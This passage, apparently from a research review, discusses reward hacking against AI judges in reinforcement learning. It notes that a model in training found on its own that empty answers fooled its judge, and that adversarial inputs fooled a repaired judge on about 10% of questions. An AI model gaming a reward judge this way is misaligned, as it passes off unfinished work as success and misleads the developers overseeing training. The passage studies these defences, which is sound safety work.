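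The repair also worked against empty answers, a trick the model had found by itself and the cause of most of the original judge's false positives in training. A search on the repaired judge found no inputs that fooled it, but a new search on other models found inputs that fooled it on about 10% of the test questions. The inputs in these tests replaced the whole answer, and nobody showed that a model in training would discover them, so the 10% figure does not estimate how often training would exploit the judge.

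Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. If so, a repaired judge may need further repairs as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Developers could also warn human raters about known tricks, but the seven studies used automatic rewards, so they do not show how well this would work.
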